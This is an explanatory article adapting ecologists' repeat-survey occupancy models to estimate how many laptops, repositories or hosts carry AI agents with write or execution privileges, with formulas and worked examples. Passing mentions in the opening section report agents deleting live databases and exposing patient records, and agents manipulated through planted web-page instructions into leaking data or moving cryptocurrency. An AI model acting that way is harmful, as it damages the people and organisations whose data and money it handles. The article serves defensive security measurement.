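# Estimating how many AI agents can write or execute when surveys miss some of them

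## Why a count of agents is not their prevalence

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. A tool is a function the software can call to do something such as search the web, edit a file or run a command. Some agents can only read, while others have write privileges, which let them change data or state outside the model, or execution privileges, which let them run code or commands. The prevalence of agents with write or execution privileges is the share of units, such as repositories, laptops or servers, that have at least one of them.

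The share of units with an agent is usually estimated by scanning the units for traces. Scans miss some agents, so the share of units where a scan finds one tends to be lower than the true share, and a single scan can't show by how much. Ecologists have the same problem with toads that stay silent and plants that lie dormant as seed. Their statistical methods use one set of survey data to estimate both how many sites a species occupies and how often surveyors miss it, and much of this work also applies to agents.

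### What these agents can do

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a detector for agents on Windows computers. Their working definition of an agent is software that calls a language model (over the internet or on the same machine), runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its environment. This covers both a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines. The script has no installer, so an inventory of installed software will not list it. Either one normally acts with the privileges of the user who runs it, so it can delete any folder that user can delete.

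Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total downloads. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since they count installations and leave out private copies. The figure is also a share of tool downloads, so it doesn't show how many machines have an agent with an action tool.

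The privileges matter because they determine how much damage a mistake can do. Stein lists agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes these incidents to the tools the agents held. A faulty agent that has only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot delete anything. Privileges also limit the damage from misuse. Criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency, and a malicious instruction planted in a web page can do that kind of damage only if the agent that reads it has a tool to act with. Oversight through permission reviews and shutdown procedures covers only the agents that somebody has listed. Canale and Soulis make this point about research on attacks against agents, which assumes that an organisation knows which agents run where.

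A security team needs to know the prevalence of agents to forecast its losses. Even if it knew that one in a thousand laptops with an agent loses data each year, it would also need to know how many laptops have an agent.

### Two ways for a unit to come back empty

If a scan finds no agent on a laptop, either the laptop has none or the scan missed one. Ecologists call the second case a false absence. Both cases appear as zeros in the results.

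A false absence can occur when an agent is idle during the scan. In trials that Canale and Soulis ran on one workstation, a single scan caught an intermittent agent only about one time in three. Developers also keep traces of agents out of public view, often for tidiness. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 20% of projects with agent configuration files keep all of them out of the shared repository.

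Sometimes a count is zero because of the detector's limits. Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, searched rule files, in which developers write standing instructions for coding agents, for binding clauses with words such as "must" and "never". Their detector worked only on English text. They found 276 rule files among the repositories that scored zero. Of these, 215 were in English and did lack such clauses. The other 61 were in Japanese, Chinese and other languages, or in no language the software could identify, so their zeros did not show whether they contained binding clauses. The team could separate the two groups because it had the files. When a scanner finds no trace of an agent, there is no file to check, so a missed agent looks the same as an absent one.

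### One survey cannot separate prevalence from detection

We write ψ (psi) for prevalence and p for detection probability, the chance that one survey finds the agent in a unit that has one. The naive estimate is the share of units where the survey found an agent, with no correction for misses. We assume for now that the scanner never flags a unit without an agent and that the surveyors drew units at random.

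A randomly drawn unit has an agent with probability ψ. If it has one, the survey finds it with probability p. The survey therefore flags the unit with probability ψ × p. Over N units the expected number of hits is N × ψ × p, and dividing by N gives

expected naive estimate = ψ × p

If detection varies from unit to unit, the formula still holds, with p as the average over the units that have agents.

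A survey that finds agents on 120 of 1,000 laptops gives a naive prevalence estimate of 12%. That result is expected if the true prevalence is 40% and the detection probability p is 0.3, or if the true prevalence is 12% and detection is perfect. Every row in the table below fits the survey equally well.

| True prevalence (ψ) | Detection probability (p) | Laptops with an agent | Found | Missed | Share of "clean" laptops that have an agent |
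|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 280 | 32% |
| 24% | 0.5 | 240 | 120 | 120 | 14% |
| 15% | 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 3% |
| 12% | 1.0 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0% |

Scanning more laptops does not correct for the agents a survey misses. The usual 95% margin of error around 12% is about two percentage points with 1,000 laptops and about 0.2 with 100,000. If the true prevalence is 40%, the larger survey's estimate is more precise but still far too low. Without knowing p, the surveyors can conclude only that prevalence is at least about 12%.

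Changes in detection can also distort trends. If prevalence stays at 40% while a scanner update raises the detection probability p from 0.3 to 0.45, the naive estimate rises from 12% to 18%, which would look like a 50% increase in prevalence.

The assumption of a random draw also needs checking, because it can fail just as badly. Díaz and colleagues studied repositories to which agents had submitted code, and looked for rule files and other signs that a team had organised its work around agents. Among repositories with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity on GitHub, 65.3% had at least one such sign. When the results were weighted to represent all 116,211 repositories in the population, the figure was 21.7%. This threefold gap comes from the choice of repositories, so correcting for missed agents would not remove it.

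### The answer ecologists found

We can solve this problem by surveying the same units several times, over a period short enough that their true state does not change. A wetland with the record 0 1 0 0 1 had toads all along, so its three zeros are misses. We can use misses like these to estimate the detection probability p, and then use p to estimate how many of the wetlands with only zeros have toads that nobody heard.

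MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, turned this reasoning into a model that estimates ψ and p together. They call the units "sites" and prevalence "occupancy". They tried the model on records from volunteers who had listened for frogs and toads, three minutes at a time after sundown, at wetlands around Washington and Baltimore. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%, while the model put occupancy at 49%. The standard error was about 13 percentage points, so the size of the correction is quite uncertain, but the raw share was probably too low even though the sites had received almost nine visits each on average. The correction was small for spring peepers, a frog in the same records, which the volunteers heard at 83% of sites and the model put at 85%.

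A year later, Tyre, Tenhumberg and colleagues (2003) published a similar model in *Improving precision and reducing bias in biological surveys*. Their p is occupancy and their q is detection, which can confuse anyone who reads the two papers together. They were mainly concerned with how misses distort conclusions about habitat. In their simulations, surveyors who overlooked a species on only 20% of visits underestimated how strongly habitat affected its presence. An analyst who missed some agents would likewise underestimate how strongly a company's size affects how many agents it has. Their detection probability also includes the chance that the animal is inside the survey area during the visit. For an agent, that corresponds to the chance that it is running, or has left some trace, during the scan.

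The idea has older roots. MacKenzie and Royle (2005), in *Designing occupancy studies*, list independently developed techniques going back to 1987 and 1990.

Correcting for missed detections can change a ranking. For *The Bees among Us*, MacIvor and Packer (2016) put out nest boxes for solitary bees at sites across Toronto for three years. Of the six most common species, the one that ranked fourth by detections had the highest estimated occupancy. This result assumes that each species occupied the same sites in all three years, so that each year counts as a repeat survey. If bees moved in or out of sites between years, the model counted some true absences as misses.

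### Plants that surveyors overlook

Surveys miss plants too, even though plants stay where they are. Wyngaarden and DeMarche (2026), in *Imperfect detection biases occupancy estimates in plants*, gathered published detection probabilities for 1,427 kinds of plant and lichen and found a mean of 0.46, so one survey misses a typical plant in that collection slightly more often than it finds it. Plants with dormant phases were harder to detect on average, as the researchers had expected. But such traits explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in detection probability, most of which was associated with the genus and the particular publication.

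The same researchers then studied snorkelwort, a rare annual that grows in rain-filled pools on granite outcrops in the southeastern United States. One experienced observer surveyed 217 pools at Arabia Mountain and 90 at Heggie's Rock, both in Georgia, two to four times in each growing season from 2023 to 2025. Detection was high, averaging 0.87, but no single survey detected the plant in every pool where the observer found it that season.

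In the 2025 data, the model estimated that 8% of the pools at Heggie's Rock had at least an even chance of being occupied when it used one survey, and 51% when it used four. At Arabia Mountain, the share rose from 56% to 79%.

The paper's abstract says occupancy was underestimated by up to 43%, which is easy to misread. The figure is the difference in percentage points between 8% and 51%, the shares of pools whose estimated probability of occupancy was above one half. Such a threshold can exaggerate a difference, because a modest shift in many estimated probabilities moves many pools across it at once. The shortfall in the naive share is smaller. At p = 0.87, one survey misses on average 13% of the occupied pools. A single visit also provides no repeats from which to estimate p. The pools weren't chosen at random either, since the researchers started with those where snorkelwort grew in 2022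 and added empty ones within five metres. Still, the case shows that relying on one survey can badly distort a model's estimates of which places are likely to be occupied, even when the observer detects the plant in nearly nine out of ten occupied pools.

### What exists for AI agents

Scans for agents are known to miss a great deal. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories by several methods. In their snapshot from October 2025, they found 850,157 commits (saved changes to code) that bore the marks of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching for the agent's own account name, the signal most adoption studies rely on, found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The miss rate for whole projects is probably lower, because one recognised commit is enough to flag a project that has hundreds. But 850,157 is only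 a minimum. Khosravani and Mockus state that the true total is unknown, and without it their census cannot supply a value for p. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, similarly warns that projects with no visible evidence of agents may still use them significantly.

No one appears to have gone from saying that these counts are too low to estimating ψ and p. Several searches of preprints and one of the wider web, on 6 December 2026, found no published occupancy model of AI agents, with or without write or execution privileges, though they could have missed one. The one-in-three detection rate for an intermittent agent was measured with a synthetic agent on a single workstation, which gives no reason to expect the same rate across a company's machines.

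Other studies involving AI use related methods. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, uses capture-recapture, which infers how much several incomplete lists all missed from how far they overlap. The result is a number of actions, whereas prevalence is a share of units. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses the Good–Turing estimator, a standard tool for inferring what a sample has missed, to estimate how many theorems language models know. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) instead uses machine learning as a survey tool to help find animals, and an occupancy model to allow for the ones it misses.

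A closer precedent is a count of rooftop solar installations in France. In *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2026) applied detection-probability methods from ecology to aerial photographs. Their software detected 589,623 installations. After correcting for false alarms and misses, they estimated 822,981, with a capacity of 4.03 gigawatts, compared with 3.90 in the grid operator's records. They measured the miss rate by checking whether installations identified by other means appeared among the detections, rather than by repeating the survey. The software found 84% of real installations at the benchmark stage but only 61% after all later processing steps. A scanner for agents could similarly be less accurate on an office network than in a laboratory, which is a good reason to measure p on the kind of machines the survey covers.

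## Deciding what to count: the unit, the privilege and the period

A detection probability has meaning only once surveyors have defined what a scan should find. Before scanning, they must choose the unit to score as having an agent or not, the list from which to draw units, the privilege an agent needs in order to count, and the period over which a unit's state must not change. These choices can change the result as much as missed agents do.

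### The unit

The unit can be a repository, a laptop, an internet host (a machine with a public address) or a user account. A team that wants to know how many machines an agent could damage will count laptops. For agents that run on a vendor's servers, accounts are a better unit than laptops. An employee who connects a chatbot to the company calendar may leave no trace on the laptop, but the connection shows in the settings of the employee's account.

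Prevalence is higher when the unit counted is larger. Suppose each team in a company has ten laptops, and a random 10% of the company's laptops have an agent. The probability that a team has no agent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of teams have at least one. If colleagues copy one another's tools, the agents will cluster in fewer teams and that share will be lower, though it can't fall below 10%.

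Internet scans show the same effect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools in a format any compatible agent can use. In May 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys found 12,520 MCP servers that anyone could connect to without a password, at 8,758 internet addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). Counting servers gives 43% more units than counting addresses.

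### The list and its duplicates

An estimate covers only the units on the list. A company's device-management records may leave out contractors' laptops, and scanning the listed laptops repeatedly won't find agents on the missing ones. Suppose 20% of the 1,000 laptops in the records have an agent, as do half of the 250 laptops left out. True prevalence is 325 out of 1,250, or 26%. A survey that corrected perfectly for the agents its scans missed would still estimate 20%, because the detection probability p applies only to scanned units.

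A list can also include the same deployment many times. ARTEX, a program released for authorised security testing and later adopted by criminals, uses AI agents to probe computer systems for weaknesses. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that Censys found 1,465 hosts running exposed copies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* explains that about 650 of them belonged to two groups of identically configured hosting infrastructure, leaving about 815 distinct installations. That figure excludes both groups entirely, and counting each as one deployment would add two.

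The larger number is the right count of machines that could launch an attack. The figure of 815 is closer to how often people have chosen to set up ARTEX, though one operator may run several installations.

Counting duplicates changes shares as well as totals. According to TechRadar, 155 of the 1,465 hosts, or 11%, also ran at least one other tool common in cyberattacks. The share among distinct installations is 19% if none of the 155 belonged to the two large groups, and close to zero if all of them did.

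Duplicates also make an estimate look more precise than it is. A scanner will probably find either all the hosts built from one template or none of them, so 650 such hosts carry little more information than two. Surveyors can merge duplicates before they draw a sample. If they discover them only afterwards, they can weight a deployment by 1/k each time it is drawn, where k is the number of times it appears on the list.

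Missed installations, on the other hand, lower the ARTEX count. Its control console doesn't need to face the internet, so Censys thinks the worldwide total is probably higher. Renamed and translated copies are also in circulation, and a scan that looks for the original's markings could miss them. Counting a wider category of software gives a larger number. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Shadowserver, which also scans the internet, found about 4,200 exposed instances of AI hacking tools.

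### Published, downloaded and called

Stein's study for the UK government's AI Security Institute counts published tools, specifically those that developers offer through MCP servers. A share of tools doesn't measure prevalence among agents, but the study is still useful here because the same collection of tools yields three quite different estimates of how common action tools are.

Action tools make up 36% of the published tools, perception tools half and reasoning tools the remaining 13%. With the server as the unit, 11,174 of 19,388 servers, or 58%, offer at least one action tool. By downloads, the share of action tools is the one that rose from 27% to 65%. (Stein's shorter summary for the institute starts the rise at 24%.)

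Nobody observed agents using the tools, although that rise is often called a rise in usage. The package registries count installations of a whole server, so Stein assumed that each installation used every tool on the server once. Each installation of a server with one tool for editing files and nine for reading them therefore adds one action use and nine perception uses, even if the server's owner only edits files.

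Publishing, downloading and calling a tool are separate events. A developer can publish a tool that nobody installs. A programmer who sets up a fresh virtual machine every morning may download the same tool each time. An agent uses the tool by calling it, and only a call can change a file.

Servers from registered companies hold about 5% of the published tools but account for 58% of the downloads, 45 million out of 78 million. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. As a check, he compared downloads with records of use from Smithery, an online registry of MCP servers. Software and IT tools made up about 80% of uses on Smithery but about 90% of downloads, which suggests that the download figures somewhat overrepresent developers.

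The rules for entering the collection also affect the count. A server was a candidate if it was in Smithery's registry or in a GitHub repository with at least one star and the words "mcp server" in its name, description, tags or README (the file that introduces a repository). A language model then checked that each candidate was an MCP server, and the README or description had to set out its tools clearly. These checks and the removal of duplicates cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388.

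Requiring one star is a sensible way to keep abandoned experiments out of a catalogue, but in a survey of risk it would leave out some of the units that matter most. For example, a private server that a company writes to let agents change its payroll database will never earn a star. The collection also lacks tools built into an agent, such as a coding assistant's own command line. Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. They are a lower bound on the number of tools, but the share of action tools among the missing ones could be higher or lower than 36%.

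### Which privilege counts

A model's privileges are separate from its skill. In a chat window, a model may only be able to draft an email, but the same model can send it if it has a tool for that. A survey therefore can't measure privilege by recording which model each laptop uses.

Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own hardware. Its "tool-calling" label means that a model can write a request for a tool in a form that other software could carry out, but it does not show whether any such software is connected. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found that over 48% of the Ollama hosts it observed advertised tool-calling, and took this to mean that the hosts could execute code and reach other systems. That reading goes too far, because the 48% measures the models' skill, and the share of hosts with write or execution privileges could be much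 lower.

Even after setting skill aside, "has write privileges" can mean three things.

A privilege is *granted on paper* if a settings file, manifest or tool list includes it. This is the easiest meaning to scan for. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*, summarising work by TrendAI Research, mentions 70 public hosts that offered agents a tool named execute_sql. The tool runs any query on a database, so on paper an agent with access to it can delete every record.

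A privilege is *reachable in practice* if the agent's attempt to use it would succeed. An agent with the execute_sql tool, for example, may be unable to delete records because the tool's database account is read-only. Surveyors can check with a harmless test, such as having the agent create and remove an empty file. An agent may also be able to reach privileges that it lacks on paper. If it has permission only to edit files, it may still be able to run commands by editing a script that the computer runs at startup.

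A privilege is *exercised* if the agent has used it during the period. The commits that Khosravani and Mockus traced to Claude Code are evidence of this, since each one records a change to code. Such evidence is hard to dispute. But a count based on it would leave out an agent that received full access to a server yesterday and has not yet used it, although that agent could do the same damage as one that has.

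Suppose that settings files grant an agent write access on 300 of 1,000 laptops, that the access works on 240 of them, and that the agent changed a file last week on 90. Prevalence is then 30%, 24% or 9%, depending on which of these is counted, even if the survey misses nothing. If surveyors scan settings files and then activity logs, a laptop that turns up only in the first scan may have an idle agent. Counting it as a miss by the second scan would be wrong, because that scan detects activity, not permission.

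A team forecasting losses needs the reachable meaning, because an agent can do damage only through actions that succeed. The team must also decide how to treat agents that ask for approval and which actions to include. Claude Code, for example, can ask the user before it acts or run in a mode that skips the questions. It seems best to count both set-ups and record which is which, since a user can switch between them in a moment. Stein's action tools include some that log in to a website, place a phone call or move a robotic arm, and a team worried about deleted files may want a narrower list.

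### Why exposure is neither agency nor privilege

*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up from 164,088 in October 2025. A server exposes software if anyone on the internet can reach the software. Censys scans every public address in IPv4, the older but still widespread internet addressing system, so its list of units is about as complete as such a list can be, but what it found is difficult to interpret.

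*Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) counts servers running 44 products. The most common is n8n, with 113,926 servers, or 43% of the total. It runs workflows that link services such as Slack and Google Drive, and these workflows can include AI models. An n8n server that copies invoices into a spreadsheet every night has write privileges, but it has no agent if no language model chooses its actions. The count also includes vector databases, which store text so that software can search it by meaning, and model servers, which produce text and may have no tools.

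OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can connect to their personal accounts, comes closer. Sabin reports more than 54,000 exposed control panels for it. A control panel is good evidence of an agent, but it doesn't show which accounts the owner has connected or what the agent is allowed to do in them.

Many agents with both agency and privileges are missing from such a count. A coding agent on a laptop behind an office firewall can delete files but can't be detected from the internet. OpenClaw's normal set-up is also local, as Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) points out, so the 54,000 panels belong to people who changed it. Ollama also accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes a setting.

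Security flaws are a separate matter. About 77,000 of the n8n servers ran versions with a recently disclosed critical flaw, which affects how easily an outsider could take them over. Censys cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove a system is vulnerable or compromised.

The growth in the count may be more reliable than its level. In a preview, Censys (2026) reported more than 294,000 addresses with one of 43 tools, up from about 183,000. These totals are roughly a tenth higher than those in the final report, but both versions show growth of just over 60%. Scans that miss some software can still measure growth correctly if they catch the same share each time. For OpenClaw, that share could fall if, say, more owners learned to hide their control panels.

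### The period

Closure is the assumption that a unit's true state does not change between the first and last survey. A longer period allows more surveys, but it also allows more changes and raises the number of units that have had an agent at some point. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 laptops have an agent on any given day, and that each month 20 users remove theirs while 20 others install one for the first time. Prevalence on any day is 10%, but over a year 340 laptops, or 34%, will have had an agent at some point.

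The Ollama scans show how much a count over a long period can exceed a count on a single date. SentinelLABS recorded 175,108 distinct hosts over 293 days. A post on longform.social put the number exposed on 11 May 2026 at 25,000 to 30,000. The long count is six or seven times the short one, but this ratio is rough because the dates and scanning methods differ. The 293-day data also suggest that fewer hosts were exposed at any one time than the total implies. Scanners observed 36% of the hosts exactly once, while the 13% seen more than 100 times, about 23,000 hosts, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

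A host seen in only one scan may have run for just an afternoon. It may also have run all year while the other scans missed it, but this is unlikely to be true of many hosts if a scan finds a running host most of the time. Or the computer may have changed its address and been recorded as a new host. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, and these often reassign addresses. In all three cases, the detection history is a single 1 among zeros. If the host was really gone, the zeros are true absences, and a model that treats them as misses will underestimate the detection probability and overestimate the prevalence on any given day.

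Tracking over time may also explain an unusually high count for OpenClaw. Censys found over 21,000 exposed instances on 31 January 2026 and more than 54,000 in the count behind its later report. The *OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard* (2026), an anonymous tracker, listed 816,988. Its entries have first-seen and last-seen dates, so it may have counted the same deployment again each time its address changed. But the tracker describes its instances as active, so this is a guess, and 816,988 is a weak basis for any estimate.

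A survey should be short enough that the number of agents barely changes while it runs. Growth of 63% in nine months works out at 5.6% a month. If agents spread across a company's laptops at that rate, their number would rise by about 2.5% during a two-week survey, which is small compared with the usual margin of error. Over nine months, the rise would far exceed that margin. Net growth also understates turnover, because removals offset installations, so surveyors need to use their own data to check closure, the assumption that no agents are added or removed during the survey.

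The right period also depends on the privilege. An installed agent is still present when idle, and idleness only makes a scan less likely to find it. Under a definition such as "changed a file today", the same laptop would switch between having an agent and not having one from day to day, and no two-week survey could satisfy closure. The surveyors could instead ask whether an agent changed a file at least once during the two weeks. The answer is fixed for each laptop, but they would need logs covering the whole two weeks to establish it.

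Entries in a catalogue can also date from different times. Stein read the descriptions of servers created before October 2025 on the first of that month, and those of newer servers on 1 February 2026. The collection would therefore miss a file-editing tool added to an older server in December.

### Putting the definition in writing

The counts differ in what they observed and in what they could not reach.

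| Source | Unit | Privilege observed | Sampling list | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein, published tools | MCP tool | On paper | Starred GitHub repositories and Smithery | Private servers, tools built into agents |
| Stein, downloads | Installation of an MCP server | On paper | 3,854 servers with registry data | Private copies, servers hosted remotely |
| Censys, in Hinton | Internet host | None | Public IPv4 addresses | Machines behind firewalls, products outside the 44 |
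| Censys, in Lake | Host running ARTEX | None tested | Hosts reachable from the internet | Consoles that don't face the internet, renamed copies |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama host | None (tool-calling is a skill) | Hosts reachable from the internet | Installations with the default local setting |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit | Exercised | More than 180 million repositories | Agents that leave no mark |

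None of these gives the prevalence of agents with write or execution privileges on a company's laptops. A security team that wants that number could begin with a definition like this one:

> Prevalence is the share of company-issued laptops that have at least one qualifying agent throughout the period from 1 to 12 March 2027. An agent qualifies if a language model chooses its actions in a loop and it could, under the user's normal account, change a file outside its own folder or run a command, even if it must ask the user first. We draw laptops at random from the device-management records of 26 February, with one entry per serial number. The survey leaves out contractors' own laptops and agents that run only on a vendor's servers.

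Under this wording, a laptop counts as having an agent if it has a coding assistant that could edit the user's files, even if nobody opens the assistant during the fortnight. A laptop that runs Ollama with a tool-calling model counts as having none unless another program executes the model's tool calls. If an employee installs an agent on 4 March, the laptop still counts as having none, even though later scans may find the agent. The team should record any such laptops it learns of, because they show how well closure held.

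## Estimating presence and detection together from repeat surveys

Once a team has a definition and a list of laptops, it can scan each laptop several times within the survey period, recording a 1 for every scan that finds a qualifying agent and a 0 for every scan that doesn't. This row of digits is the laptop's detection history. The single-season occupancy model, which MacKenzie and colleagues published in 2002, gives the probability of any such history in terms of prevalence ψ and detection probability p. The estimates are the values of ψ and p that make the recorded histories most probable. "Single-season" means that the model assumes closure throughout the survey.

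### The probability of a detection history

The model assumes that a laptop has an agent with probability ψ. If it has one, each scan finds it with probability p, and if it has none, every scan returns 0. *Using presence-only and presence–absence data to estimate the current and potential distributions* (Gormley, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) uses the same two-layer form to model sambar deer in Australia, with one equation for where the deer were and another for what the surveyors found.

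Take the history 0 1 0 0 1. Two scans found an agent, so the laptop has one, and under closure it had one during all five scans. The probability of the history is ψ, multiplied by p for each hit and by 1−p for each miss:

Pr(0 1 0 0 1) = ψ × (1−p) × p × (1−p) × (1−p) × p = ψp²(1−p)³

A history of five zeros can arise in two ways. Either the laptop has an agent and all five scans missed it, which has probability ψ(1−p)⁵, or it has no agent, which has probability 1−ψ. Only one of these can be true of a given laptop, so we add them. For K scans:

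Pr(all zeros) = ψ(1−p)^K + (1−ψ)

If a laptop was switched off during a scan, the surveyors should leave a blank rather than record a 0. A blank contributes no factor to the product, so the history 1 0 – 1 1 has probability ψp(1−p)p². A 0 would count as a miss by a scan that never ran, which would lower the estimate of p. Blanks make the occupancy estimate only slightly less precise. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, losing 20% of the surveys raised its standard error by 11% on average.

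### Why the pattern of hits reveals p

Suppose the team scans N laptops K times each, gets at least one hit on n of them, and records h hits in total. If the laptops are independent of one another, the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the individual histories. Read as a function of ψ and p, this product is the likelihood:

L(ψ, p) = ψ^n p^h (1−p)^(nK−h) × [ψ(1−p)^K + (1−ψ)]^(N−n)

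The first part comes from the laptops with at least one hit, and the second from those with only zeros. An ordinary spreadsheet with a maximising routine can find the pair of values that makes L largest.

It isn't obvious from this formula how the data can separate ψ from p. A rearrangement by Karavarsamis and Huggins (2018), in *Two-stage approaches to the analysis of occupancy data I*, makes it clearer. Write p* for the chance that at least one of the K scans finds an agent that is there, so that p* = 1 − (1−p)^K. A randomly drawn laptop then gets at least one hit with probability ψp*, and the likelihood becomes

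L = (ψp*)^n (1−ψp*)^(N−n) × p^h (1−p)^(nK−h) / (p*)^n

The factors before the multiplication sign depend on how many laptops had a hit. Those after it contain p but not ψ, and depend only on the histories of laptops with a hit. We can therefore estimate p from those laptops alone, and then get prevalence by division:

estimated ψ = (n/N) / p*

If any scan of a laptop gets a hit, all the zeros in that laptop's history are misses, as with the wetlands where volunteers heard toads. If scans usually succeed, such laptops have histories like 1 1 0 1 1, and if scans usually fail, most have a single 1 among zeros. The problem with single surveys also appears in the algebra. With only one scan per laptop, h equals n and p* equals p, so the part that contains only p reduces to 1 and gives no information about p.

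### A worked example

In this invented example, a company has 1,000 laptops, and 40% of them have an agent. A team scans each laptop five times, and each scan has a 0.3 chance of finding an agent that is there. On average, the results would be as follows.

| Scans with a hit | Laptops with an agent | Laptops without one | What the team sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 600 | 667 |
| 1 | 144 | 0 | 144 |
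| 2 | 124 | 0 | 124 |
| 3 | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The chance that all five scans miss an agent is 0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about one in six, so p* is 0.832. The expected naive estimate is 0.4 × 0.832 = 0.333, or 33%, compared with 12% from a single scan.

The team can estimate both unknowns from the last column, which is the only one it sees. The 333 laptops with a hit produced 144 + 248 + 159 + 44 + 5 = 600 hits, an average of 1.80 each. Under the model, that average should be 5p/p*, which is 1.49 if p is 0.2, 1.80 if p is 0.3 and 2.17 if p is 0.4. The team therefore estimates p as 0.3 and prevalence as 0.333 / 0.832 = 40%.

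Karavarsamis and Huggins offer a shortcut for estimating p, which is to count only the scans after a laptop's first hit. The agent is then known to be present, so each later scan is a fair test of detection. In the example, about 891 scans follow a first hit and 267 of them are hits, which gives p = 0.30 again. Dividing all 600 hits by the 1,665 scans of the 333 laptops with at least one hit gives 0.36, which is too high because it leaves out the 67 laptops whose agents every scan missed. The corresponding estimate of prevalence is 37%.

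Results from a real sample would vary around these averages. The standard error of the prevalence estimate is about two percentage points with 1,000 laptops and about six with 100.

When p is much smaller, the problems are worse than a wide margin of error. Suppose a team scans 100 laptops five times each, with a prevalence of 60% and a detection probability of only 0.05. It would expect hits on about 14 laptops and a second hit on only one or two of them, so its estimate of p would depend on those one or two laptops. When Karavarsamis and Huggins simulated this case, the median estimate of occupancy was 0.475 instead of 0.6, even after they discarded the runs in which the estimate reached 1 or more. MacKenzie and colleagues advise distrusting an occupancy estimate close to 1 if p is below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven surveys. Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly are more pessimistic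 about the method in general. In *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models* (2013), they show that the equations often have several solutions, some with fitted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and that the estimates are unstable when data are sparse.

### The chance of an agent after clean scans

The two terms for an all-zero history also give the probability that a laptop with only clean scans has an agent. It is the share of the total that comes from missed agents:

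Pr(agent | K clean scans) = ψ(1−p)^K / [ψ(1−p)^K + (1−ψ)]

For the invented company, this is (0.4 × 0.168) / (0.4 × 0.168 + 0.6) = 0.067 / 0.667, or about 10%. The table shows the same proportion, with agents on 67 of the 667 laptops that have only zeros.

The answer depends heavily on prevalence. With p = 0.3 throughout, the chance that a laptop still has an agent is:

| Prevalence (ψ) | After 1 clean scan | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
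|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 74% | 58% | 40% | 10% |

In an engineering department where four in five laptops have an agent, a laptop with five clean scans is about as likely to have one as an unscanned laptop in the company overall.

### How many scans are enough

Suppose a team wants probability C of finding an agent on a laptop that has one. All K scans miss it with probability (1−p)^K, so the team needs (1−p)^K to be no more than 1−C. Taking logarithms gives the minimum number of scans, rounded up to a whole number:

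K = log(1−C) / log(1−p)

At p = 0.3 that comes to 7 scans for 90% confidence, 9 for 95% and 13 for 99%.

*Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* (Ahizi, Kouman and colleagues, 2021) used this formula after 195 night surveys at 38 sites in Côte d'Ivoire. A single observer visited each site on three or five consecutive nights and looked for a lamp's reflection in the animals' eyes. The estimated detection probability was 0.75 for the slender-snouted crocodile and 0.81 for the West African crocodile. For the slender-snouted crocodile, log(0.1)/log(0.25) is 1.7 and log(0.05)/log(0.25) is 2.2, so surveyors need two visits for 90% confidence and three for 95%. For the West African crocodile, two visits are enough for either confidence level.

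In the field, at every site where the observer found slender-snouted crocodiles, he or she had found them by the second night. This supports the formula less than it may seem to, because it excludes sites where the crocodiles were present but missed every night. Ahizi and colleagues advise caution about inferring absence because they omitted several influences on detection from the analysis.

C is the chance of a hit if an agent is present, which differs from the chance that a laptop has no agent after clean scans. The second chance also depends on prevalence. At p = 0.3 and a prevalence of 40%, eight clean scans bring the chance of a hidden agent below 5%. At 90% prevalence, it takes fifteen. At 5% prevalence, the chance is already 5% before the first scan.

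There is no agreed standard for an acceptable risk of a miss. In *Managing threatened ungulates in logged-primary forest mosaics in Malaysia*, Rayan and Linkie (2020) treated a false-absence probability, (1−p)^K, above 0.15 as too high to support conclusions about occupancy. At p = 0.3, five scans give a probability of 0.168, just above that threshold, and six give 0.118.

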